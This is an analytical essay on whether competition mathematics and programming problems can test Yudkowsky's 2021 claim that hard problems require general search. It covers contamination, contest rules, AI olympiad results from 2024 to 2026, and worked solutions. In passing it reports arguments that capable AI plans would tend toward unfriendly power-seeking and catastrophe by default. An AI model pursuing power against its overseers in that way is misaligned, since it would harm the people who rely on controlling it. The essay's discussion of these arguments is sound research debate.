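# Are competition mathematics and coding problems novel enough to test claims about general search?

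## What was claimed in 2021, and what "novel" can mean

Mathematical olympiads and programming contests are timed competitions in which entrants solve short, precisely stated problems and judges check the answers. AI researchers also use these problems to measure their systems, and in 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that solving sufficiently hard problems takes a general kind of search over possible actions, and that a large store of shallow learned patterns would not be enough. The contest results can support this argument only if the problems are hard enough and new enough for it to apply to them.

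### The argument of September 2021

Yudkowsky made the argument in a series of text conversations with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. In the first, on 5 and 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether people could build AI that reasons well without pursuing goals of its own, and in doing so they discussed how minds solve hard problems. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of it his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, so he may well have put the claim differently to someone else.

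Yudkowsky described search in words, using two functions that are labeled R and S here. R gives the result of each possible input x, such as the movements of a cat's limbs or the steps of a proof, and S scores that result. Searching means finding an x for which S(R(x)) is high. For a proof, x is a sequence of steps, R(x) is the statement those steps establish, and the score is 1 if that statement is the desired theorem and 0 otherwise. A search is general when the same method finds high-scoring inputs across many kinds of problem, whereas a chess engine searches only among chess moves. Yudkowsky usually calls thinking that picks steps by their expected consequences "consequentialist" cognition, but he chose the more abstract wording because people kept interpreting that term too narrowly.

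A system can search in this sense without laying out its options and comparing them. Ngo raised the example of writing a poem while looking only a few words ahead, and Yudkowsky answered that planning is one way to succeed at search. He also described a cat that fails to catch a mouse. Small parts of its brain change as a result, and next time the cat looks up the adjusted patterns. Nothing in the cat weighs alternatives at that moment, yet the lookups all tend towards catching mice. He therefore warned against examining a brain neuron by neuron and concluding from each one that no search is happening. The outward sign of search is that a system reaches the same result from different starting conditions, as when a human finds food in one environment and then in another.

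This breadth makes the claim harder to test. If a well-tuned lookup can be part of a search, then the contrast between search and mere patterns has to depend on how far from familiar cases the system still works, not on the mechanism alone.

Ngo and Yudkowsky used "shallow" roughly to describe patterns that work near the training examples and fail a little way outside them. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an interaction among "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He contrasted these with "deep problem-solving patterns", which carry over from one kind of task to another. On his account, humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning that once served for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. He compared shallow patterns to a book of regulations, which would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" to match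 a person who watches the world and works out what to do. In a further conversation with Ngo on 14 September, Yudkowsky said that deep patterns carry over so far because, although the brain is large, the coherence in it is simple, and a simple pattern can hold across cases that resemble each other only weakly.

Why should training produce anything deep at all? Some problems, Yudkowsky said, are difficult because they contain a great many subproblems. A separate trick for each would do, but an easier way to handle them all is to use patterns that fit together, and he expected many kinds of training to stumble on such patterns before they stumbled on a separate solution for every piece. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, a MIRI report, later presented a similar thought as a matter of cost. Suppose that N obstacles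 could come up in a task, that only k of them do, and that finding a way past any one of them costs c units of computation. Storing every answer in advance costs Nc. Working the answers out as obstacles appear costs kc, plus some amount G for learning a method general enough to do it. The general method is cheaper whenever

G < (N − k)c,

and that will hold if the possible obstacles vastly outnumber the actual ones. Barnett and Gillen, who argue without the symbols, add that stored answers also generalise badly when an entirely new class of obstacle turns up.

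Any conclusion drawn from the inequality depends on the estimate of N. A system could store the few hundred standard techniques that olympiad problems may draw on, but it could not store an answer for every way of combining them, because there are far too many combinations. Much of the disagreement about contests is over whether N should count techniques or combinations.

Yudkowsky also hedged the claim, though later retellings tend to omit this. When Ngo summarised him as thinking that an AI able to solve such tasks "will need" general search, he objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about what current methods would find first. He described an alternative in which huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns overlap and recombine into larger structures that can do advanced engineering, and called it one of the more plausible "miracles" that anyone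 could name in advance. He also suspected that large transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-3) would not learn the deep patterns through gradient descent, the standard training method, though he said he could be wrong. Today's contest-winning models descend from GPT-3, with a good deal of extra training. In terms of his 2021 position, their success could mean either that training found general search where he doubted it would, or that shallow patterns can do more than he thought.

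### Ngo's reply

Ngo was willing to suppose that some level of intelligence requires deep patterns, but he thought that level could be well above the human one. He thought an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being much less "agentic", by which he meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. He argued that humans have both understanding and agency because of their particular history. Their ancestors had to spend their days surviving, and each individual had to learn about the world afresh because the genome carries so little knowledge. A network trained on mathematics problems faces neither pressure. Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence for his view, since it already performed some reasoning tasks while showing little agency. He expected that a system could become far better than humans at proving theorems without acquiring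 any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky partly agreed with him about formal theorem-proving.

Ngo pressed the point again a few months later, in a comment on Raemon's (2022) retelling of the argument. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* considered a machine that writes plans for curing cancer, and concluded that most plans good enough to work would involve the unfriendly pursuit of power. Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to proving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem at the time) to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, yet it plainly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis as well. Whether the argument holds must therefore depend on something about the task, but he could not see what.

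Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, observed that a program for almost any task on the list would probably search through actions and evaluate their consequences, as chess programs do. This separates two questions that were mixed in the original conversation, whether hard problems require search and whether a search strong enough to solve them brings goals about the world with it. A mathematics contest score can be evidence about the first question but has very little to do with the second, which was Ngo's main concern.

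### Shah's summary and its corrections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized the debate for his Alignment Newsletter and sent the draft to both participants in November 2021. The draft said that plans with a large effect on the world require forecasting, weighing consequences and searching for routes around obstacles, and that "long lists of shallow heuristics" were unlikely to be enough. Over email, Yudkowsky had Shah change "his main argument" to his argument in this dialogue. He also asked for "by default" where Shah had written that catastrophe follows unless people find a way to constrain the system's goals. He objected most strongly to a passage in which Shah had him say that narrow AI, working from shallow heuristics, might conceivably do better alignment research than humans but probably would not. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from how powerful the work was, however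 it was done.

Shah published the revised version in January 2022, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"*. It keeps the sentence about long lists of shallow heuristics word for word. That sentence is probably the best short statement of the 2021 claim, since Yudkowsky left it unchanged when he corrected the sentences around it. But it is about high-impact plans and doesn't mention mathematics, so applying it to olympiad problems extends the claim. The extension has some basis in the September conversation, where Yudkowsky remarked that human mathematics is "very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

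In his own opinion, printed below the summary, Shah expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist planning. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break. If Shah is right, no line separates heuristics from planning, and a contest result can show at most how deep a model's heuristics have become.

The phrase "hard novel problems" is a shorthand for what the claim covers, but it does not occur in the conversations of 5 and 8 September 2021. Ngo spoke there of "novel tasks" and Yudkowsky of "novel domain learning", and in November Yudkowsky mentioned "novel Starcraft plans" to Shah. The nearest wording dates from 2024, when Barnett and Gillen wrote of "hard, novel science". The shorthand looks like a later paraphrase, and its meaning depends more on the word "novel" than the 2021 statements did.

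### The contests and the models

Three competitions supply most of the results in dispute. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. Entrants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day, and write full proofs. Human markers grade each proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students in teams of three who share one computer. At its World Finals, teams have five hours to solve about a dozen problems by writing programs. A program counts only if it passes all the judges' hidden tests within time and memory limits. Teams rank by problems solved and then by time, with a penalty for rejected attempts. Codeforces is a website that holds programming rounds of two to three hours throughout the year. It tests programs automatically and gives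 each entrant a rating that, as in chess, rises and falls with results against other entrants.

The systems that do well in these contests are reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of working before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a reward when an attempt succeeds. Mathematics and code suit this method because a computer can often check the answer. A model trained this way may try an approach and backtrack when it fails, which looks like search. The dispute is over whether it is general search or a shallow imitation of how people write when they are searching.

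Language models learn from vast collections of text, much of it from the internet, and this training data may already contain a test problem, its solution or a close variant. This is called contamination. A model may be able to solve a contaminated problem by recall alone, even if the problem looks hard.

### Three senses of "novel"

A problem can be new to a model, meaning that neither it nor a close variant appeared in the training data, even if it is familiar to people. For example, an IMO problem should be new to the model on the morning of the contest, although its setters already have a solution.

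A problem can also be new in the sense that nobody has solved it. Mathematicians call this an open problem, and whether a problem is open depends on human knowledge rather than on a model's training data. Using open problems gives some protection against contamination, because a solution that does not exist cannot be in the training data. The protection is limited because a problem listed as open may already have a solution in an old paper that has gone unnoticed.

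In the strictest sense, a problem is novel if solving it requires a technique or concept that experts in the field cannot find in earlier work. In recombination, by contrast, every technique is already known and the achievement is combining them.

A problem can be novel in one of these senses and not in another. If someone picks two forty-digit numbers at random and asks for their product, almost certainly no model has been given the question and no person has answered it, yet it takes only the multiplication taught at school. Some open problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Albert Einstein's special relativity required a new idea in 1905, but any physics student can now learn it from a textbook.

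Barnett and Gillen call a task novel when it would require an AI to do things it was not initially trained to do. They admit that this is imprecise and instead offer a scale that runs from copying the training data, through finding Go strategies nobody has seen before, to inventing special relativity from scratch. The scale moves from newness to the model to new ideas, and a contest problem falls somewhere in between. Their "hard tasks" must also have a very large space of possible action sequences, success that can be defined only by its outcome, and a wide range of obstacles. They have projects like the Manhattan Project in mind, and a combinatorics problem that takes an afternoon falls well short of that.

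Yudkowsky's argument from subproblems requires less novelty than people sometimes demand. It requires that no stored answer fits the problem and that there are too many possible obstacles to store. Someone may already have solved the problem, and the solution need not contain a new idea. For example, a cat can catch a mouse in an unfamiliar room without inventing anything. There is still a reason to ask for new ideas. Yudkowsky himself described shallow patterns that overlap and recombine, and such patterns might be enough to produce a solution that only rearranges known techniques. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that choosing which techniques to combine, out of an enormous number of combinations, is exactly what he meant by search.

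### When a result counts as evidence

In a written exchange that Shah and Yudkowsky's November discussion reproduces, Ngo complained that consequentialism, as Yudkowsky used the term, might be too poorly defined to yield any predictions, and he asked for impressive ones made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard for an idea he saw as closer to probability theory than to Newton's law of gravity. Yet he gave credit for advance prediction himself in another 2021 conversation with Ngo, about whether GPT-3's abilities supported a rival view. He allowed that they were some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who seemed to have made something like a prediction of them.

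Probability theory gives the rule behind this. Let C be the 2021 claim and E some result. Then

odds on C after E = odds on C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C),

where P(E | C) is the probability of the result if the claim is true. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Above 1, the result supports the claim; below 1, it counts against it; at 1, it changes nothing, however impressive the result may be.

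By this rule, success alone is poor evidence for the claim. If the claim is true, only a model that has learned general search can be expected to solve a hard problem, but if the claim is false, a model that has learned only shallow patterns may solve it too. Success is therefore, if anything, slightly more likely when the claim is false, because there are more ways to succeed. A useful result has to include some information about how the model succeeded.

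Suppose a laboratory has two models that have learned the same material, but has trained only one of them to reason at length. Let E be the result that the reasoning model solves a problem and the plain model fails. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

| Problem | P(E) if the claim is true | P(E) if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
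| Hard and unseen | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 80% |
| Contaminated | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 52% |

If hard problems take search, the result is fairly likely on the unseen problem, because the plain model cannot search. If shallow patterns are enough, the plain model should often succeed too. The 0.10 allows for the chance that the extra training only added more shallow patterns. On the contaminated problem, both models usually recall the solution. When only one succeeds, the cause is mostly luck in recall, which is about equally common whether the claim is true or false.

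In practice, nobody may know which row applies. If there is an even chance that the problem was contaminated, the two probabilities average 0.255 and 0.10, the ratio drops from 4 to 2.55, and the probability of the claim ends at 72%. If the chance of contamination is nine in ten, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability ends at 58%. A long run of solved problems doesn't fix this, because ratios multiply only when the results are independent, and results on problems that leaked from the same website into the same training data are not independent.

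## The case that contest problems are a fair test

New contest problems seem both hard and unseen, because few contestants can solve them all and the setters keep them secret until the exam. The 2021 conversations in which Yudkowsky and Ngo briefly agreed on how to recognise a shallow learner also support using them.

### The 2021 test

Ngo had suggested that an AI might have only a shallow understanding of how to make things happen in the world. Yudkowsky took this to mean that people could check for shallowness by giving the system an example "mildly outside the dataset" and watching it fail. "Roughly speaking, yes," Ngo replied. Neither defined "mildly", and they had trouble finding a clear case. Yudkowsky suggested that a future GPT-4 might predict the answer to "27 * 18" and still not know the area of a rectangle 27 meters by 18. He partly retracted this in the same message, because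 Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, had shown that the two questions were closely related.

The argument for contests is that a new olympiad problem is at least mildly outside the dataset, so a shallow learner should fail on it. Reasoning models now solve nearly all such problems, so they are not shallow learners in the 2021 sense.

Human results suggest that going from past problems to new ones is not trivial. Olympiad contestants also train on past problems, and most still fail to solve much of the new exam. At the 2026 IMO, the median score was 16 out of 42.

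### How the contests choose their problems

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each participating country except the host may propose up to six problems with solutions. The problems should be new and must not have been used in or suggested for another competition. A committee in the host country picks a shortlist. A jury of the national team leaders receives it a few days before the exam and chooses the six contest problems. A leader who finds that the team, or anyone who helped prepare the team, already knows a shortlisted problem must report this to the jury.

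The rules on secrecy are strict. From their arrival until the end of the second exam, leaders may not communicate with their contestants except in an emergency. Shortlisted problems that the jury does not choose stay confidential until the end of the next year's olympiad. In 2026, countries had to submit proposals by 17 April, leaders saw the shortlist on 10 July, and students sat the exams on 15 and 16 July. If a model finished training before the exams, its training data could have contained one of the problems only if the problem had leaked or someone had independently published a very similar one.

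At the ICPC World Finals, judges prepare the problems in private and write their own solutions before the contest. The hidden tests also give some protection against recall, because a program remembered from a similar older problem will usually give wrong answers or run too slowly unless the entrant adapts it.

### Scores at the mathematical olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's specialized systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let software check every step of a proof. The systems then took two to three days. Their score is weak evidence about general search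 because they were closer to a chess engine than to a general reasoner.

On the 2025 International Math Olympiad (IMO) problems, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points. The models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, collected the OpenAI researchers' account of their test. They said their model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and that three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and settled the score only when they all agreed.

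Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, worked within the same time limit. It can explore several possible solutions in parallel and combine them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart report that IMO coordinators, who mark the students' papers, graded the model's proofs by the same criteria. They add that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the process that produced them.

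Some people at the olympiad were unhappy even with that description. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the event, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from going through official channels. The post also asks for controlled tests under conditions that someone outside the companies sets and publishes. This is a serious objection to ranking a model against students, but it matters less for the 2021 claim, because both companies published their proofs and any mathematician can check them. However, a published proof does not show how many failed attempts came before it or how much computation those attempts used.

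Publicly available models did much worse on the same exam. *MathArena* (2025) tested about 50 models on seven competitions, using new problems as soon as they came out to avoid contamination. The best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on these competitions overall, yet models scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO. The public models were presumably trained on much the same web text as the two that won gold, so they should have done better if that text had contained solutions to the 2025 problems. The difference probably came from what the two companies added, whether training, thinking time or both.

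In July 2026 several models got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42. Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that it allowed no human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading.

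Anthropic gave a more detailed account of its own score of 42 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on how it tested the model. The model solved each problem four times, without tools and with a limit of 256,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. One of the solutions came from a rerun at a lower effort setting, after the model had used up its token limit. A solution passed only if all three AI models on a grading panel judged it correct, and all 24 passed. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

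Anthropic's model produced 24 correct solutions out of 24, so its score did not come from picking the best of many attempts. But the test contained only six problems, and four solutions to one problem are weak evidence of how the model would do on another. A model with a 61% chance of solving any new olympiad problem would solve all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The results from other models and from 2025 therefore add a good deal of evidence. Anthropic also checked its grading rubrics against solutions that were already public, so the problems count as unseen only if the model's training had ended before those solutions appeared.

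Cheaper models did well too. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, describes a test of eight models. The conditions were generous, since Cline kept each model's best attempt on each problem and had other AI models grade them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold, and its best attempts cost about 12 cents. The weakest model, a small version of Qwen 3.6, scored 16, the same as the median student.

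The weaker models lost most of their points on problems 2, 3 and 6, where the median student scored at most one point. This is mild evidence against recall, because a memorized solution is no harder to repeat when the problem is hard to solve. But the hardest problems may also have the fewest similar problems in the training data, in which case a shallow learner would fail on them too.

### Scores at the programming contests

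OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, which no human team managed. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the system received the same PDF as the students, had the same five hours, and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems. An experimental model solved the last and hardest one after nine submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Willison (2025) later added that the system could run its own code but had no internet access.

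Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten ICPC problems, competing online under the organisers' guidance and starting ten minutes after the students. Google DeepMind (2025) put its combined time at 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The total can exceed the contest's five hours because the ICPC adds up the times at which a team solves each problem.

A system that can run code and submit nine times gets help that an IMO entrant doesn't. It can write a program, see that it fails and try another, so the computer or the contest judge does part of the evaluation. Human teams work the same way, so the contest is fair to them. But proofs written without tools are better evidence of whether the model itself has learned to search, because it has to assess whether an argument is making progress without outside feedback.

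The evidence from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO for secondary-school students, is weaker. OpenAI's system reached the 98th percentile in 2025. In IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025), one committee member explains that the IOI invited AI companies as a result of talks about sponsorship, and another warns of the backlash at the IMO over a lack of transparency. The IOI thanked OpenAI as a new sponsor at the general assembly. This doesn't suggest that the score was wrong, but an organisation that takes money from an entrant is not an ideal referee. IOI's *IC 2026 Feb Minutes* (2026) record that the committee was planning to discuss an AI competition for that year's olympiad, to be run more formally than the last.

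### "General-purpose" methods

A high score supports the claim about general search only if the method behind it is general. The OpenAI researchers whom Willison quotes said that theirs was. Alexander Wei attributed the IMO result to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and to letting the model compute for longer, and denied that the method was narrow or specific to the task. Noam Brown contrasted it with earlier systems for Go and poker, where researchers spent years getting a system to master a single game. Brown also said that the new techniques helped with work that is hard to check, such as proofs several pages long, and that the model thought for hours, whereas OpenAI's earlier o1 thought for seconds. Their colleague Sébastien Bubeck described the results as "genuinely creative proofs for hard, novel math problems".

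The programming results partly support this. OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models at the ICPC, and Google used versions of Gemini Deep Think in both contests. An olympiad geometry proof and a fast program for a network problem have little in common on the surface. If one kind of model does both well, either it has learned something that carries over between them, as one would expect from the 2021 claim, or its training supplied enough separate patterns for each. The companies have not published enough about that training for outsiders to tell which.

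Google disclosed that it gave its IMO model extra help. Luong and Lockhart write that they trained the model further on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, gave it a curated collection of high-quality solutions, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Students get similar help from their coaches, so this isn't cheating. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because a collection of worked solutions is what a shallow learner would need to match a new problem to an old one. OpenAI's result is easier to interpret, if one accepts the company's description of its method.

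### What the argument has to assume

The case assumes that a problem new to the contestants is also new to the model. The IMO's screening depends on what the proposers and team leaders remember. They know a very large number of competition problems, but a model may have been trained on decades of national contests, journals and web forums in many languages, including pages that no leader has seen. The rules also focus on competitions, so a problem that closely resembles an exercise in an obscure textbook can pass without anyone breaking them. The screening is therefore good evidence that the exact problem is new, but weaker evidence that no close variant exists. How often the problems, or near copies of them, appear in models' training data has to be measured.

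The argument also rests on the assumption that shallow patterns would have failed. The usual reason for thinking so is that techniques can be combined in so many ways. Suppose there are 300 standard techniques and a solution uses five of them in the right order. That gives 300⁵ possible sequences, or about 2.4 trillion.

But a solver doesn't need to store the sequences if it can tell after each step whether the step helped. It then has at most 300 options at each of five steps, or 1,500 in all, and learned associations might be good enough to pick the promising ones. Olympiad setters try to prevent this by choosing problems in which the natural first steps lead nowhere. It is much less clear whether they succeed against a model that has seen far more problems than any student, and the argument depends on their succeeding.

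Yudkowsky did not take this assumption for granted in 2021, at least for formal mathematics. In the same conversation, he said his model of intelligence did not rule out a shallow mind proving the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, if it remembered a wide enough range of proof patterns and searched deeply enough.

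## The case that contest problems need only known techniques

A contest problem can be new and difficult but still solvable with methods that every well-trained contestant knows. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, that solving contest problems involves "a very constrained set of techniques", whereas a research mathematician will try anything. If Litt is right, a model could win a gold medal just by recombining known techniques, so the medal might be poor evidence that the model can search.

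### What makes a problem hard

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, developed this view in two essays about the 2025 IMO. In the first, which Epoch AI published before the exam, he wrote that every IMO problem requires careful proof-writing and a good knowledge of an advanced school syllabus aimed at competitions. The easier problems require little else, while the harder ones also require abstraction, creativity and depth. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the problem's subject instead of plugging numbers into formulas. Creativity means coming up with something new when a straightforward use of background knowledge isn't enough. Depth is the number of steps in the solution. The hardest problems take many steps, each with a new abstraction.

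Solvers can often make up for a lack of creativity with labour, which Burnham calls grinding. He gives an example in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which Grok's maker, xAI, paid for. The parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° about the origin, and the solver must find where the old and new curves cross in the lower right quadrant. Models apply the rotation formula and solve a fourth-degree equation. A clever student notices that, because the parabola is symmetrical, rotating it is the same as reflecting it in a certain line. The crossing point lies on that line, so the student only needs to solve a quadratic equation.

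The difference grows on harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which very few contestants managed. The problem gives one property of a function and asks for a proof of another. People work towards the proof through general facts, such as that the function never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, producing what Burnham describes as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers looks like AlphaProof's. AlphaProof failed on that year's two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arranging things, and Burnham saw no way to solve those through long, routine work.

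Models can also replace creativity with knowledge that contestants don't have. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), about roads between cities, is related to Gabriel graphs. Burnham doubts that any contestant knew of them, but several models identified the connection. Grok 4 Heavy got further with it than earlier models, but then made an inference that is valid only for a finite number of cities.

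Grinding through cases until a chain of steps reaches the theorem is still a search in Yudkowsky's sense, though a narrow one. Burnham was asking whether models are creative, and a solver could search very well without being creative. His analysis is relevant to the 2021 claim mainly where it shows that the next step was so obvious that a solver hardly had to search.

Burnham also warned that medals are an unreliable measure, because the cutoff for gold depends on the students' scores and a problem that is hard for students may be easy for a machine. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but nearly all of that was for a gold won by grinding, which he wrote "might tell us nothing". He gave language models only a 5% chance of producing either a creative solution or any solution to Problem 3 or Problem 6, which are usually the hardest. Two language models then solved Problem 3, which met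 the literal terms of the 5% forecast, but he argued afterwards that the problem had been unusually easy that year.

### The problems of 2025

As evidence, Burnham compared the 2025 difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, with what the models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done (Epoch AI, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025). Chen rates problems in steps of 5 (*Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, 2025). A 25 is a medium problem and the lowest rating at which members of a top country's team might conceivably have trouble. A 40 is too hard to be the second problem of an exam day. A 50 is "brutal", which at the IMO means that fewer than about five students solve it.

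| Problem | MOHS rating | Subject | Result for the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Solved, with pages of algebra in place of one insight |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Solved by grinding |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Solved by the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Solved by the usual human route |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Solved by the usual human route |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Not solved |

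No problem had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50, where a result would have been most informative. Since 2000, only one other IMO had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May 2025. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in two of its four attempts, although each attempt was the best of 32 drafts. Burnham concluded that the gold medals showed improved reliability but no new ability. The evidence for reliability was that the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission for each.

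That conclusion is about progress between May and July 2025. Even if a result added nothing to what people knew in May, it could still bear on the 2021 claim, which depends more on whether shallow patterns would have been enough to solve the five problems.

The ratings can't settle this, because they are one coach's opinion of what is hard for people. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (writing as vEnhance, 2024) advised experienced students to stop using the scale. He also quotes the trainer Arthur Engel, who said a problem goes "from impossible to trivial" for a student who has solved a related one in training. The same is probably true of models. The scale can also fit models badly, since no public model solved Problem 1 in MathArena's test, although it was the easiest problem for people.

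### A problem that yields to substitution

Problem 3 concerns functions f that turn positive integers into positive integers. For all positive integers a and b, the number f(a) must divide

b^a − f(b)^f(a),

where ^ marks a power. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most c × n for every such function and every n. The answer is 4. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, reaches it by putting particular numbers into the condition.

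1. Put n for both a and b. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It clearly divides the second term, so it also divides n^n, and every prime factor of f(n) is a factor of n.
2. Put a prime q for a and any n for b. If f(q) is more than 1, step 1 makes it a power of q, and a standard result called Fermat's little theorem then shows that q divides n − f(n). If this happens for infinitely many primes, n − f(n) has to be zero, so f(n) = n, which is below 4n. Otherwise f(q) = 1 for every large prime q.
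3. Put an odd prime p for a and a large prime q for b. Now f(p) divides q^p − 1. If f(p) were more than 1, p would divide q^p − 1 too, and it is possible to choose q so that it doesn't. So f(p) = 1 for every odd prime.
4. Put any n for a and an odd prime p for b. Now f(n) divides p^n − 1, which is not a multiple of p. So f(n) has no odd prime factors, and it must be a power of 2.
5. Put any n for a and 5 for b. Now f(n) divides 5^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5^n − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n.

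One example shows that no number smaller than 4 works. Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n. This function meets the condition, and f(4) = 4 × 4.

The proof consists of five substitutions, and a trained student would try most of them early: the same number twice, then primes, then a small number. Each one immediately gives a new fact about f, so the solver can tell that it helped. Some steps also allow more than one choice, and 3 would work as well as 5 in the last one. The models' proofs follow the same path with minor variations. A solver still has to choose, but there are so few candidates and the feedback is so clear that Problem 3 is a weak test of search.

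### A problem that does not

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid of squares so that exactly one square in every row and every column is left uncovered. The tiles may differ in size but may not overlap.

The natural guess is to leave a diagonal uncovered. Every row then needs a strip of tile on each side of its gap, apart from the first and last rows, which need only one. That makes 2 × 2,024 = 4,048 tiles. On a 4 × 4 grid, the same plan takes six tiles, but five are enough. In this layout each letter is one tile:

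| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | gap | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | C | C | gap |
| Row 3 | gap | C | C | D |
| Row 4 | E | E | gap | D |

The gaps and the outer tiles form a pinwheel around tile C. Because 2025 is 45 × 45, the pinwheel can repeat neatly across the large grid. The full tiling uses 44 × 44 large square tiles and 4 × 44 smaller ones along the edges, for a total of 2,112, which is Chen's answer.

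The question contains no hint that the answer depends on the square root of 2025. A solver has to doubt that the diagonal layout is best, experiment with small grids, notice the pinwheel layout and then prove that no other layout does better, which is harder still. Burnham thought that the problem required a lot of abstraction, creativity and depth at once, and as far as he could tell, no language model found even the right number. This fits the view that models were combining familiar steps. But a rating of 50 means that almost all the students failed too, and nobody takes their failure as evidence that they cannot search.

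### What changed in 2026

Several models got full marks at the IMO in July 2026, so they must have solved that year's hardest problems. Chen (2026) works through all six problems in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* without rating their difficulty, but the students' scores give a rough idea of it. Seven students got perfect scores, which suggests that none of the problems would be rated 50. Problems 3 and 6 were still very hard. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) show that only one of the six British contestants solved either of them, although the team came equal eighth out of 117 countries. On the US team, which came second, two contestants solved Problem 3 and four solved Problem 6, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026).

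These two problems probably rate about 40 or 45 by Chen's definitions. The estimate is loose because Chen warns that students score badly on a day's last problem if the second one has used up their time, and four of the six British contestants failed to solve Problem 2. Even so, the models have now solved problems in the range that was empty in 2025.

Before the 2025 exam, Burnham had also set a second condition, about how a language model solved a hard problem. If it succeeded by grinding, as AlphaProof did, he would count that only as a leap in proof-writing. A proof with substantial creativity and abstraction would be "wow" territory. A score of 42 could come from either kind of proof, so an expert has to read the models' proofs of Problems 3 and 6 as closely as Burnham read the proofs from 2025 to tell which kind they are.

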